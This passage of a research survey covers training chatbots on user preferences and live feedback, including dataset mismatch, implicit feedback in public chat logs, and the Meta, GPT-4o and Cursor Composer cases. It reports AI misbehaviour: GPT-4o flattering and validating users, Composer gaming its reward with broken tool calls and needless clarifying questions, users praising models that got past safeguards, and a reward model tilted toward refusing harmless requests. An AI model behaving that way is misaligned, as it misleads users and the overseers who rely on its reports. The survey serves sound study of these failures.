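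Studies differ even in what they count as "work". Ma and colleagues include academic tasks, while Roy Chowdhury and Garimella count coursework separately. In *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0*, Iscenko, Strand and colleagues (2026) classify only 14 percent of interactions with Google's chatbot products as work, but those products include an AI search page. The gap between Google's 14 percent and OpenAI's 32 percent therefore does not show that the two companies' users differ.

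### Languages and conversation length

The mismatch in language is easier to see, although the units differ:

| Source | Share in English | What the share counts |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM | All | Conversations |
| Chatbot Arena, to January 2024 | 77% | Conversations |
| WildChat, Australia | 61% | Conversations |
| Community Alignment | 34% | Comparisons |
| Google's chatbot products, April 2026 | About a third | Conversations |
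| ChatGPT, June 2026 | Under half | Active users, by main language |

The ChatGPT figure comes from OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), which lists Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic as the most common languages other than English. Community Alignment's share of English is close to Google's, but its annotators live in only five countries, so it lacks the same spread of other languages.

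Conversations in the public collections are short. *ThoughtTrace* (2026) reports a median of two turns for both WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, apparently counting the prompt and the reply as separate turns. More than 60 percent of conversations in each collection ended after one prompt and one reply. *I Need to Find That One Chart* (2026) reports averages of 2.54 turns for WildChat and 2.02 for LMSYS-Chat-1M, probably counting a prompt and its reply as a single turn.

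Everyday conversations are not much longer on average than those in the public collections. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) uses the ChatGPT and Gemini histories of 2,626 people in the United States. After the researchers split sessions where the topic changed, the 1.1 million prompts formed about 395,000 conversations, with an average of 2.8 prompts each.

Static datasets are much less useful for long sessions. *I Need to Find That One Chart* examined people analysing data with a chatbot and found that sessions averaged 29.5 turns, with only 24 tokens per user message. A message such as "now split it by region" means little without the earlier conversation, and a preference pair with a one-line prompt cannot teach a model to keep track of that context. Anthropic's single-reply training in 2022 had a similar weakness.

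### What does a mismatch cost?

*Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of prompts separately from that of answers and judges. The NVIDIA team started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained to imitate a larger model's answers. They had it answer two sets of prompts, one from real LMSYS conversations and one written by a language model. A large reward model scored several answers to each prompt. The highest-scoring answer became the chosen response, and a random one became the rejected response.

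They trained one copy of the model on each set, then tested both on 1,024 LMSYS prompts held back from training and on the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval. The same reward model judged the results. These are win rates against the starting model, in percent, with 95 percent confidence intervals over three training runs:

| Training prompts | LMSYS test prompts | AlpacaEval prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Real, from LMSYS | 70.5 ± 1.2 | 71.6 ± 2.0 |
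| Synthetic | 67.3 ± 1.0 | 73.3 ± 1.1 |

On LMSYS prompts, training on LMSYS prompts scored only 3.2 points higher than training on synthetic prompts. An untrained copy would score 50, so the synthetic prompts still produced 17.3 of the 20.5 points gained, or 84 percent. On AlpacaEval, the synthetic prompts did better. The intervals for the two win rates overlap, but the average reward scores also favoured the synthetic set, and those intervals do not overlap. The real prompts were therefore better only on a test made of similar prompts.

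The same starting model produced both sets of answers and the same judge scored them, so neither response shift nor rater shift can explain the result. However, the starting model had already learned from 100,000 answers to other LMSYS prompts, which may have left both copies less to learn about them. The team also used LMSYS prompts to choose settings and decide which version of each model to keep, which may have favoured the LMSYS-trained copy. And a reward model's score on LMSYS prompts is only a rough proxy for how satisfied someone using a chatbot in 2026 would be.

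The same team also measured the benefit of training on fresh answers. With one of their own losses in place of DPO, online training raised the win rate on LMSYS prompts from 70.2 to 78.6 percent. That is more than twice the gain from matching the prompts, provided the online learner has access to the true judge, so in this setting response shift lowered the win rate more than prompt shift did.

These results support the view that broad capability transfers. A model that learns to answer clearly, follow instructions and stay on the subject can do the same on questions it has never seen, and this seems to explain most of the gain in the NVIDIA experiment. But both sets contained general chat prompts, so the experiment provides little evidence about transfer to a different kind of task. Meta's experiment with semi-online training tested this, and training on chat prompts alone made the model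 worse at mathematics.

### How datasets age

A dataset that matched use when its makers collected it will not match for long. Rijo's figures, based on a million consumer messages a month, show how the mix of ChatGPT requests changed in just over two years:

| Share of requests | July 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Practical guidance | 26.1% | 28.1% |
| Technical help | 13.5% | 4.6% |
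| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% |

A developer with 10,000 prompts from July 2024 would have about 200 requests for images and other media, while a current sample of the same size would have 880. Counting each old media request 4.4 times would correct the proportions, but it would not add kinds of requests that people had not yet thought of making by then.

The change in proportions may matter less than it appears. Suppose a reward model agrees with users on 75 percent of technical questions and 60 percent of everything else. The fall in technical questions from 13.5 to 4.6 percent would lower its overall agreement by only 1.3 percentage points. Requests that are rare in the data are a bigger concern, because nobody knows how well the reward model will score responses to them.

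People keep making new kinds of requests, partly because the way they use a chatbot changes over time. OpenAI reports that six months after signing up, users had tried twice as many kinds of tasks as in their first four weeks. In Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's data, the share of conversations in which people mainly express themselves grew from a few percent to about a fifth or more in every country. The share also grew among individual users, so new users don't account for all of the growth. Older datasets probably contain few such conversations, and a good reply to someone describing a family quarrel differs greatly from a good summary.

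Agent work, in which a model carries out a long task with software tools, is harder to measure. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), the source of Rijo's figures, excludes business accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The fall in technical help doesn't show that people use AI less for programming, since some may have moved to products the data excludes. A developer who matched a training set to these figures would include few programming prompts and no agent tasks.

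The answers in a dataset also become outdated. HH-RLHF compares answers from 2022 models, and UltraFeedback from 2023 models. A correct label on two weak answers may still give little help in choosing between two strong ones. Some labels become wrong over time. An answer about a tax allowance that was rightly preferred in 2023 may now state the wrong amount. Iscenko and colleagues found that questions about government services and civic obligations were almost twenty times as common as expected from the time people spend on such matters.

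Judgements of general quality may last longer, as the Chatbot Arena votes on unchanged models suggest, although Anthropic's judge became less accurate on answers from newer policies. Neither result isolates the effect of the prompts' age. To measure it, a developer could freeze a reward model and have people compare the same few models' answers to new prompts every month. If the reward model agreed with people less over time, that would point to changes in the prompts or the people. Having the same people relabel some old pairs would help to tell which had changed.

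## What can be learned from users' reactions in ordinary conversations?

People often comment on a chatbot's answer without being asked to rate it. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) give the example of a user who receives a graph and writes, "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" Researchers call this implicit feedback. It comes from the person who asked the question, so it could reduce both prompt shift and rater shift. Companies have other sources, such as reaction buttons, but outside researchers mostly work with public chat logs. These logs are offline data, and the reactions in them are to older models' answers, so response shift remains.

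### Two collections of conversations

Most of this research uses WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, the two collections introduced earlier. The first release of WildChat contains a million conversations with ChatGPT (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024). LMSYS-Chat-1M contains conversations with 25 models, collected from April to August 2023 through Chatbot Arena and a demonstration page for Vicuna, an open model.

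WildChat's users mostly had tasks of their own, while many LMSYS users came to test the models. *WildVis* (2024) finds more creative writing in WildChat than in LMSYS, along with many requests to write prompts for the image generator Midjourney. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes the LMSYS conversations as evaluation sessions in which adversarial and explicit prompts tend to come early. A complaint in WildChat is therefore more likely than one in LMSYS to come from someone who needed a better answer.

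### Recognizing feedback

Liu and colleagues labelled every follow-up message in 109 conversations by hand, 75 from LMSYS and 34 from WildChat. They sorted users' reactions into praise and four kinds of negative feedback: rephrasing the request, pointing out an error, pointing out an error and explaining how to fix it, and asking for something that was missing. Negative feedback was common, especially late in a conversation, and praise was rare.

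Later studies used language models to classify far more messages. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o sort WildChat messages by type. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WILDREWARD*, used the open model gpt-oss-120b on a sample of 10,000 follow-ups. The estimates are far apart:

| Study | Conversations | Follow-ups with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, by hand | WildChat | 92% |
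| Liu and colleagues, by hand | LMSYS | 72% |
| Jin and colleagues, GPT-4o | WildChat | 38% |
| Peng and colleagues, gpt-oss-120b | WildChat | 18% |

The first two figures are sums of Liu and colleagues' turn-by-turn counts. Their sample is small, and the LMSYS conversations came from an earlier study that had chosen them because they contained feedback. The definitions also differ, since Peng and colleagues told their classifier to count only strong, explicit evidence. It labeled 17 percent of follow-ups negative, 1 percent positive and 82 percent neutral. In a sample they checked by hand, about 86 percent of the neutral messages were new requests unrelated to the previous answer. They also removed messages of fewer than five words, which may have excluded many thank-yous.

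Some messages are ambiguous under any definition. The request to label the y-axis may be a complaint about a careless graph or just the next step in the work. *UPSHIFT* (2026), which uses such messages to personalize models, notes that a follow-up may advance the task instead of criticizing the answer, and assumes only that corrections improve the next answer on average.

Automatic classifiers also add errors. GPT-4o-mini found only 36 percent of the feedback that had been labeled by hand, and 39 percent of the messages it flagged contained no feedback. Two human annotators agreed with each other much better, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.70 (where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Peng and colleagues judged their larger classifier accurate on the positive and negative messages they inspected, but they worked with clearer cases.

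### What praise and complaints mean

An obvious way to use these reactions is to train a model to make praised answers more likely and criticized ones less likely. Liu and colleagues tried this with mixed results. On WildBench, a benchmark of difficult requests from real users, Vicuna-7B's score fell from 26.0 to 24.3 after training on reactions from WildChat and to 21.3 after training on those from LMSYS.

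Part of the problem is that users tended to praise models for answering improper requests instead of refusing, as the researchers found when they read the conversations. In both collections, prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than random ones. In LMSYS, many of these prompts were attempts to get round the model's safeguards, and the users were encouraging it to continue. Users who get a good answer to an ordinary request, such as one for a recipe, have less reason to write back.

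This pattern was weaker in WildChat, where prompts that drew praise were slightly better written than average. In LMSYS, prompts that drew praise scored much lower for quality than random prompts (0.18 versus 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1). The researchers linked praise to harmful compliance by reading examples, so their evidence shows a risk in using praise as a reward but not how often the problem occurs.

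Refusals explain little of the negative feedback. They made up less than 3 percent of answers in both collections and were about as common before complaints as before other messages. However, Peng and colleagues later found that a few complaints about refusals can have a large effect on training.

### Does it help to know what the user complained about?

A complaint often describes a better answer. To test whether that information helps, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to prompts that had drawn complaints, either from the prompt alone or with the old answer and the complaint in view. They trained two small models to imitate the new answers. For comparison, they also used new answers to random prompts. These are the scores with WildChat data on WildBench and MT-Bench, which consists of 80 shorter questions written by researchers:

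| Training data | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| New answers to random prompts | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers to criticized prompts | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Same prompts, using the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Of the three kinds of training, using the complaint gave the best results on MT-Bench and the worst on WildBench, where Vicuna ended up below its starting score. With LMSYS data, it helped only Vicuna on MT-Bench and again lowered both models' WildBench scores. Most of Mistral's improvement came from imitating a stronger model.

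One possible reason is that the complaint arrives after the prompt. If a user asks for a graph and later wants labels, the model learns to add labels that the original prompt did not mention. This may help with short, vague questions. But WildBench prompts average about 500 tokens, compared with 92 for MT-Bench, and usually state what the user wants. Liu and colleagues suggest that guessing at unstated wishes makes a model follow such prompts less closely. A reward model's ratings fit this explanation. Given only the original WildChat prompt, it rated the answer based on the complaint above the other new answer 9 percent of the time. Given the complaint as well, it did so 44 percent of the time.

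Jin and colleagues obtained better results by having Llama 3.1 8B revise its own answers and training it with DPO to prefer the revisions to the originals. They also gave the model a summary of each user's earlier preferences. OpenAI's o3 model, imitating 100 WildChat users, compared Llama's answers with ChatGPT's original ones. Llama's win rate rose from 32.5 percent before training to 46.3 percent after training on revisions written without access to the user's complaint, and to 52.0 percent after training on revisions written with access to it. Access to the complaint thus accounted for 5.7 of the 19.5 points gained. On AlpacaEval 2, it added only half a point.

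Much of the improvement also depended on a separate reward model that filtered the data. The gain was 23.4 points with the filter and 2.5 points without it. To avoid training on ChatGPT's output, the researchers kept the users' messages but replaced ChatGPT's answers with new ones from Llama. A user's complaint could therefore refer to a mistake that the new answer did not contain.

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use the complaint without writing a new answer. Suppose a user asks for "YES or NO", the model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user replies, "I said YES or NO only." The method adds this reply to the original prompt and recalculates the model's probability for each token of the old answer. The training signal for a token is

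A = log( π(token | prompt, reply) / π(token | prompt) )

In both cases, the model also sees the answer up to that token. If the probability of the comma after "YES" falls from 0.6 to 0.1, A is about −1.8, and training makes that comma less likely. If the next message is an unrelated question, the probabilities barely change, so training barely changes the model.

The team trained Qwen3-8B on 14,000 WildChat conversations selected for feedback. Its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 49.3 to 51.9 percent, compared with 50.7 percent when the conversations were selected at random. AlpacaEval 2 has only 805 prompts, so differences this small could be due to chance. The model's score on difficult mathematics and coding prompts fell slightly. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval 2 but also got slightly worse on the difficult prompts. When the team trained Qwen3-4B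 simply to imitate the logged answers, its win rate fell from 37.9 to 18.9 percent, so those answers were poor examples for a newer model.

### Learning from dissatisfaction

Users complain more often than they praise, so *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method that does not need praise. It uses WildFeedback, a set of WildChat conversations. GPT-4 had labeled 12 percent of them as showing dissatisfaction and 5 percent as showing satisfaction. The answer the user disliked becomes the rejected response. In each round, the current model writes a new answer, which becomes the chosen response without anyone checking that it is better.

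After two rounds, the WildBench score of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model rose from 55.1 to 58.3, while ordinary iterative DPO lowered it to 51.4. The chosen answers stay close to what the model currently writes, and the rejected ones remain clearly different. Wang and colleagues argue that this keeps the training signal from weakening as the model improves.

It is less clear that real dissatisfaction matters. The same method raised the score slightly more, to 59.3, with data from UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 rated the answers and no users were involved. With the 7-billion-parameter model, hiding the complaint when generating the new answer lowered the final score only from 51.7 to 51.0. The benefit may therefore come mostly from how the method builds its pairs. Longer answers also explain some of the gains on AlpacaEval 2. The larger model's win rate rose by 8.7 points, but by only 1.4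 after adjustment for length.

### A reward model built from reactions

A reward model can apply what it learns from past reactions to new answers. Peng and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b sort users' follow-ups into five levels, from clear rejection to clear satisfaction, and discarded the neutral ones. This left 186,000 answers, each with a level from 1 to 4. Their reward model, WildReward, learns to predict the probability that an answer is above each level. If it gives an answer a 90 percent chance of being above level 1, a 60 percent chance of being above level 2 and a 10 percent chance of being above level 3, the score is 1 + 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.1 = 2.6. Unlike the Bradley-Terry model, this method doesn't need pairs of answers to the same prompt.

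WildReward did about as well as several reward models trained on preference pairs. The table gives the percentage of correct choices on four benchmarks:

| Reward model | Parameters | RewardBench | RM-Bench, hard | PPE, human preferences | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildReward | 8 billion | 86.0 | 69.7 | 62.5 | 66.0 |
| Athene-RM | 8 billion | 84.8 | 51.4 | 64.6 | 70.1 |
| INF-ORM | 70 billion | 95.1 | 54.0 | 64.2 | 70.2 |

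It leads most clearly on the hard part of RM-Bench, where a judge must choose the correct answer even when the wrong one has a more attractive style. Peng and colleagues suggest that this ability comes from users' complaints about long but wrong answers. The comparison leaves out Skywork-Reward-V2, the stronger 2025 reward model described earlier.

Some of the labels may reflect the classifier's opinion instead of the user's. If a user's follow-up was unclear, the instructions let gpt-oss-120b label the answer positive or negative based on its own judgment of the answer's quality. The researchers also labeled about 12,000 answers positive because the user had reacted well to a similar message nearby in the conversation. By their figures, about 55,000 of the 186,000 labels were positive. Their first sample had 17 complaints for every positive reaction, a ratio that would have produced only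 about 10,000 positive labels. Most of the positive labels therefore seem to rest on weaker evidence than explicit approval.

A second check by gpt-oss-120b found 572 cases, 0.3 percent of the data, in which a user had complained about a proper refusal, and the researchers corrected those labels. With the corrections, a 4-billion-parameter version of the model was 90.4 percent accurate on harmful requests, where refusing was the right choice, compared with 28.5 percent without them. But its accuracy on harmless requests, where a helpful answer was right, was 72.0 percent with the corrections and 97.0 percent without them. The corrections therefore also made the model prefer refusals in many cases where they were wrong.

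The team then used WildReward to train Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Offline DPO on the starting model's answers raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate only from 33.1 to 33.8 percent, while online DPO with the same reward model raised it to 41.3 percent. Stored reactions can therefore guide training on new answers, although the reward model is still based on users' reactions to old ones.

### More users or more careful users?

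When Peng and colleagues compared datasets of equal size, those with ten times as many users produced better reward models. Jin and colleagues likewise got better results from 1,268 users than from the same amount of data from ten. More users bring more kinds of requests as well as more opinions, and neither comparison separates their effects. WildChat identifies users only by a coded form of their IP address, and conversations from one address may come from more than one person. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) therefore advises caution about results for individual users.

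With many occasional users, some will choose carelessly. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose a way to identify them when a chatbot shows two answers side by side. The answers come from two models, A and B, and experts first estimate how often A's answer is better, a share called μ. Each user has an attentiveness η between 0 (choosing at random) and 1 (choosing carefully). The user then picks A with probability

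½ + η · (μ − ½)

If μ is 0.74, a fully attentive user picks A 74 percent of the time, and a user whose attentiveness η is 0.5 picks it 62 percent of the time. Over 50 comparisons, the fully attentive user would pick A about 37 times and a user choosing at random about 25 times, give or take three or four. The method estimates how attentiveness varies across all users, then uses each person's choices to estimate that person's attentiveness, without analyzing the text of the answers.

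Cai and Li tested this on 400 simulated users who each made 50 choices, with a reward model making the careful ones. Keeping only the 80 percent of users who seemed most attentive raised the win rates of DPO-trained models over the starting model by 1 to 6 points. When both answers came from the same model, μ was 0.5 and filtering made no difference.

Real users would be harder to sort. The average Chatbot Arena voter cast fewer than three votes, which is too few for a useful estimate. The method, as tested, also assumes that μ is the same for everyone. Someone who carefully chooses B because they prefer its shorter answers would look careless, and removing their votes would increase rater shift. Cai and Li suggest grouping users or taking their prompts into account when this assumption fails.

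### Evidence from people

Most of these improvements are on benchmarks scored by a language model or a fixed answer key. Jin and colleagues also asked ten people to judge 50 answers each. The participants preferred the two versions trained on user conversations to the starting model 72.6 and 74.0 percent of the time. This is good evidence that the training improved the answers, but the participants were judging other people's conversations. They also did not compare these versions with models trained without the users' complaints, so the study does not show how much the complaints contributed.

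Peng and colleagues tested WildReward on 948 reactions that were not in its training data. It was better than conventional reward models at distinguishing answers that drew positive reactions from those that drew negative ones. Before the test, two of the researchers read the negative cases and removed any that at least one of them considered a matter of personal taste. The result therefore provides little evidence about cases where users' tastes differ, which matter most for personalization. Kleine Buening and colleagues studied personalization, but used language models to simulate the users. None of these studies had the people who gave the feedback try the retrained model.

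### Who stays silent

Feedback in chat logs comes only from people who write another message. Many conversations end after a single answer, and a user who leaves may be satisfied or may have given up. Jin and colleagues' figures imply about 3.7 user messages per conversation, compared with an average of 2.5 in WildChat, so their percentages seem to exclude single-answer conversations.

Feedback buttons do not solve the problem. Wang and colleagues say that only 1 to 3 percent of users give explicit feedback and that this feedback is often extreme, though their source is a company's blog post.

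Users also report some kinds of mistakes less often than others. Suppose that out of 1,000 answers, 800 are good, 100 have the wrong format and 100 contain a plausible false statement. If users praise 2 percent of the good answers, complain about 60 percent of the format errors, and notice and report 5 percent of the false statements, the log will contain 16 compliments, 60 complaints about format and five about facts. A model trained on these reactions would learn far more about format than about facts, though both errors were equally common. Collecting ten times as many conversations would not change the proportions.

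Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, looked for signs of preference that don't require users to write anything. They recorded the mouse movements and, through webcams, the gaze of 59 paid workers reading chatbot answers. Adding these signals raised a reward model's accuracy at predicting preferences from 55 to 64 percent. But the workers had agreed to be recorded, and ordinary users may object to the loss of privacy. Gaze and mouse movements also reveal little about errors that readers don't notice.

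A developer could ask a random sample of users for a rating, including those who leave after one answer, and compare their ratings with the reactions in the log. Experts would have to check a random sample of answers for factual mistakes, because users may not notice them.

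## What happened when companies trained on live user feedback?

A company that runs a chatbot can train it on users' reactions to its latest answers, which researchers with public chat logs cannot do. Live feedback can therefore reduce response shift as well as prompt shift and rater shift. Meta, OpenAI and Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, have each described training on such feedback. In all three cases, users' measured reactions improved, but the model also picked up behaviour the company did not want.

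### Heart reactions at Meta

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold an answer to give it a heart, which they do for about one message in a thousand. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, chose hearts as a training signal partly because people who gave them tended to keep using the chatbot. A 10-percentage-point increase in the share of first-day answers to which a new user gave hearts was associated with 8 percent higher odds that the user was still active in the second week. The same increase in thumbs-up ratings was associated with 5 percent higher odds.

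The team trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on a million conversations to predict whether an answer would get a heart. Each heart applies to a single answer, so the data has no preference pairs. The lack of pairs seems to matter little when there is enough data. In a side test, the researchers split Anthropic's helpfulness pairs into separately rated answers, and a reward model trained on those answers was only about 3 percent less accurate than one trained on the pairs.

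Meta then used the reward model to score ten earlier chat models on the same 10,000 prompts, and compared each model's average score with the change in heart reactions it had produced among users. The correlation was 0.95, so Meta could use the score to screen new models before release. However, Meta had not trained any of those ten models to raise the score, and a score can become less reliable once training optimizes it.

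The researchers then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Each version used one reward model for helpfulness, with a weight of 0.7, and another for safety, with a weight of 0.3. Only the weight on predicted hearts differed:

| Weight on hearts | Live heart reactions | Helpfulness score | Safety violations in testing | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
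| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

These results amount to about 1,000, 1,097 and 1,280 hearts per million prompts. The smaller gain, from 1,000 to 1,097, has a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.7 to 18.7 percent. This interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats prompts as independent although one person may send many. The larger gain is well beyond what chance would explain.

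The models trained on hearts were more cheerful and ended about half as many answers with a follow-up question. They also tended to close conversations too early. In one example, a user said hello and the model replied that it had been nice chatting. With the highest weight, the model sometimes repeated goodbyes such as "Bye! Sending Love!" to a user who was typing gibberish. Han and colleagues traced this to the training data. People often give a heart at the end of a friendly conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one.

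Goodbyes explain little of the 28 percent gain. If a message with "bye" gets twice the usual number of hearts, making such messages 2.1 percentage points more common would raise total hearts by only about 2 percent. The warmer tone probably accounts for most of the rest, since hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

The fall in helpfulness is harder to interpret. The score comes from a reward model trained on annotators' choices, so the fall may be partly because users and annotators want different things. But Han and colleagues found that the heart model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones and sometimes gave low scores to proper refusals. They concluded that the heart model was probably useful only for improving tone and style.

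### Why another Meta team held back

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes how Meta trained the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger to increase engagement. The main reward came from trained annotators who picked the more engaging of two answers. Seven of the eight versions released from July 2024 to April 2025 increased engagement in week-long tests with users.

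The team also trained models to predict users' own reactions, such as a thumbs-up or another message within ten minutes. It decided that these predictions were unsuitable as a direct reward, for several reasons:

- Users seldom give a thumbs-up to a clarifying question but may give one to the final answer, so the predictor favours long answers over questions.
- Users often react at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common.
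- Some kinds of conversation, such as romantic role-play, have a different share of positive reactions from others. The predictor can learn to recognize the kind of conversation instead of the quality of the answer.
- A user's mood earlier in the conversation can affect the prediction more than the latest answer does.

Meta therefore used the predictions only to help choose which sampled answers the model should imitate. Annotators' preferences did not prevent over-optimization either. For the twelfth version, the reward-model win rate based on user traffic rose to 70.7 percent, but the win rate based on internal traffic fell to 43.7 percent. In the live test, engagement depth fell by 2.9 percent. The team has since tried to keep these win rates below 65 percent.

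An experiment by Nie and colleagues provides rare evidence on the effect of fresh prompts. They trained the same starting model either on prompts from the latest model's conversations or on prompts from earlier versions' conversations. The newer prompts increased depth of engagement by 10.6 percent and breadth by 1.6 percent, where breadth reflects how regularly people used the characters. Each prompt included the conversation so far, with the model's own replies, so the gain could come from newer requests or from a closer match to the model's current behaviour.

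### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on Friday, April 25, 2025. The updated model flattered users, supported their doubts and anger, and encouraged them to act on impulse. Users complained at once. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's system prompt to limit this behavior. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

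OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes several changes in a ChatGPT update that likely made the model more sycophantic. They involved user feedback, memory and fresher data, and one added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

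Individually harmless changes can combine badly. Suppose the main reward gives a candid answer one point more than a flattering one. If the thumbs signal favours the flattering answer by 0.6 points, the candid answer still leads by 0.4. A second change that favours flattery by the same amount would also leave the candid answer ahead if made alone. With both changes, the flattering answer leads by 0.2 points, and testing them separately would not reveal the problem.

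In the *New York Times* article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report a simpler explanation. OpenAI's teams traced the problem to giving too much weight to exchanges that users had liked. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI likewise blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. These accounts are compatible with the longer one, since the effect of the thumbs signal depends on its weight relative to the other rewards. But OpenAI did not describe a test of the same update without that signal, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the signal contributed.

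*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to suspect this, explaining how optimizing against a reward model can amplify a preference for agreement in people's ratings. Some static datasets also contain this preference.

OpenAI's offline evaluations had generally looked good, but none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy. In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new model. Users were also more likely to come back to it every day, according to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. The trial was not an independent check, because it measured approval, which the model's training had also rewarded.

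Some expert testers had told OpenAI that the model seemed slightly off. The newspaper reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the model too eager to validate users and keep them talking, and that staff set up a channel to discuss its sycophancy. OpenAI released the model anyway because its results with users were good, and later called this the wrong decision.

People liked the model in the trial but complained after the release, and the reason is unclear. The complaints may have come from a vocal minority. It is also possible that a compliment pleases someone who sees it once but means little when the model praises everybody's ideas. A rating of a single answer would not reveal this second problem.

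Restoring the March version of the model did not fully solve the problem. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the "last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, so the thumbs signal added in April cannot explain all of ChatGPT's sycophancy that spring. However, OpenAI was already using such ratings in some form before then.

OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when user trials look good. In August 2025 the company said it had changed how it used feedback and was working on better measures of long-term usefulness.

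### A coding model updated every five hours

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) explains how Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on feedback from programmers at work. Cursor collects billions of tokens from sessions with the current version, turns users' responses into rewards, and updates the model. Before releasing the new version, it runs tests to check that nothing has become much worse. The cycle takes about five hours, so almost all the training data come from the model being trained.

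Cursor had already trained Composer on simulated coding tasks. These simulations can reproduce a programmer's computer quite closely, but the programmer's behavior is much harder to simulate. In a live comparison using Composer 1.5, edits from the model trained on user feedback stayed in users' code 2.28 percent more often, and users sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. Response times also fell by 10.3 percent, which may have made users happier regardless of the quality of the code. Cursor gives no margins of error, so the precision of these small gains is unclear.

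Composer learned two ways to exploit the reward, one of which involved tool calls, the formatted requests it sends to read files or run commands. Cursor at first discarded any example with an invalid call, so the model learned to send broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, which avoided a negative reward. Suppose success earns one point, failure loses one, and the model succeeds on 30 percent of a certain kind of task. A real attempt then averages −0.4 points, while a broken call loses none. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

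The other problem was that Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of the reward depended on the code it changed, and it received no penalty for code it did not write. Cursor wants the model to ask when a request is unclear, but nothing in the reward kept it from asking too often. The company noticed that the rate of edits was falling and changed the reward to stabilize that rate.

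Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes such tricks more likely but also easier to catch, because users who need working code will not put up with them, and that each trick then serves as a bug report. Their argument depends, as they say, on the reward capturing what users want.

A reward for a whole session also gives little information about any single mistake. For the later Composer 2.5, Cursor inserted a short hint where an error occurred, such as a list of the available tools, and trained the model without the hint to match the probabilities it gave with the hint. Kleine Buening and colleagues did something similar with users' complaints.

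### Could the users tell good from pleasing?

| | Meta AI | ChatGPT | Composer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Hearts | Thumbs up and down, alongside other rewards | Users' responses, including what happened to edits |
| Timing | Usually during the conversation | Usually during the conversation | Within an hour of an edit |
| What users could easily judge | Tone | Tone and obvious mistakes | Whether the code did what they wanted |
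| Unwanted behaviour | Needless goodbyes | Flattery and validation | Broken tool calls, too few edits |

Programmers who use Cursor can run the code it suggests, and they usually have to deal with the consequences if it fails. Someone who asks ChatGPT whether to leave a partner can tell at once whether the answer is kind, but may need months to find out whether the advice was good. Cursor's feedback therefore reflects results more closely than ChatGPT's does. It still misses some failures, such as an edit with a hidden security flaw, which can stay in the code for months and count as a success.

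Some of these failures were also easier to fix than others. Composer exploited mistakes in how Cursor recorded and scored its work, which engineers could correct once they had found them. Meta and OpenAI had a harder problem, because people really did give hearts to warm goodbyes and positive ratings to agreeable answers. Recording these reactions more accurately would not help, so a company has to limit their influence or balance them with other judgements.

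Faster updates keep the training data close to the current model, but they leave less time for people to examine each version. Cursor's automated tests can catch broken code within a five-hour cycle, but OpenAI's testers noticed sycophancy by talking to the model, a check that is hard to repeat several times a day.

### Targeting vulnerable users

The three companies mostly reported average results, which can hide serious effects on a small group. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this risk in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already gone through safety training, and trained it further in repeated rounds. Each time, other language models played the users and rated its answers, and training made well-rated answers more likely and badly rated ones less likely.

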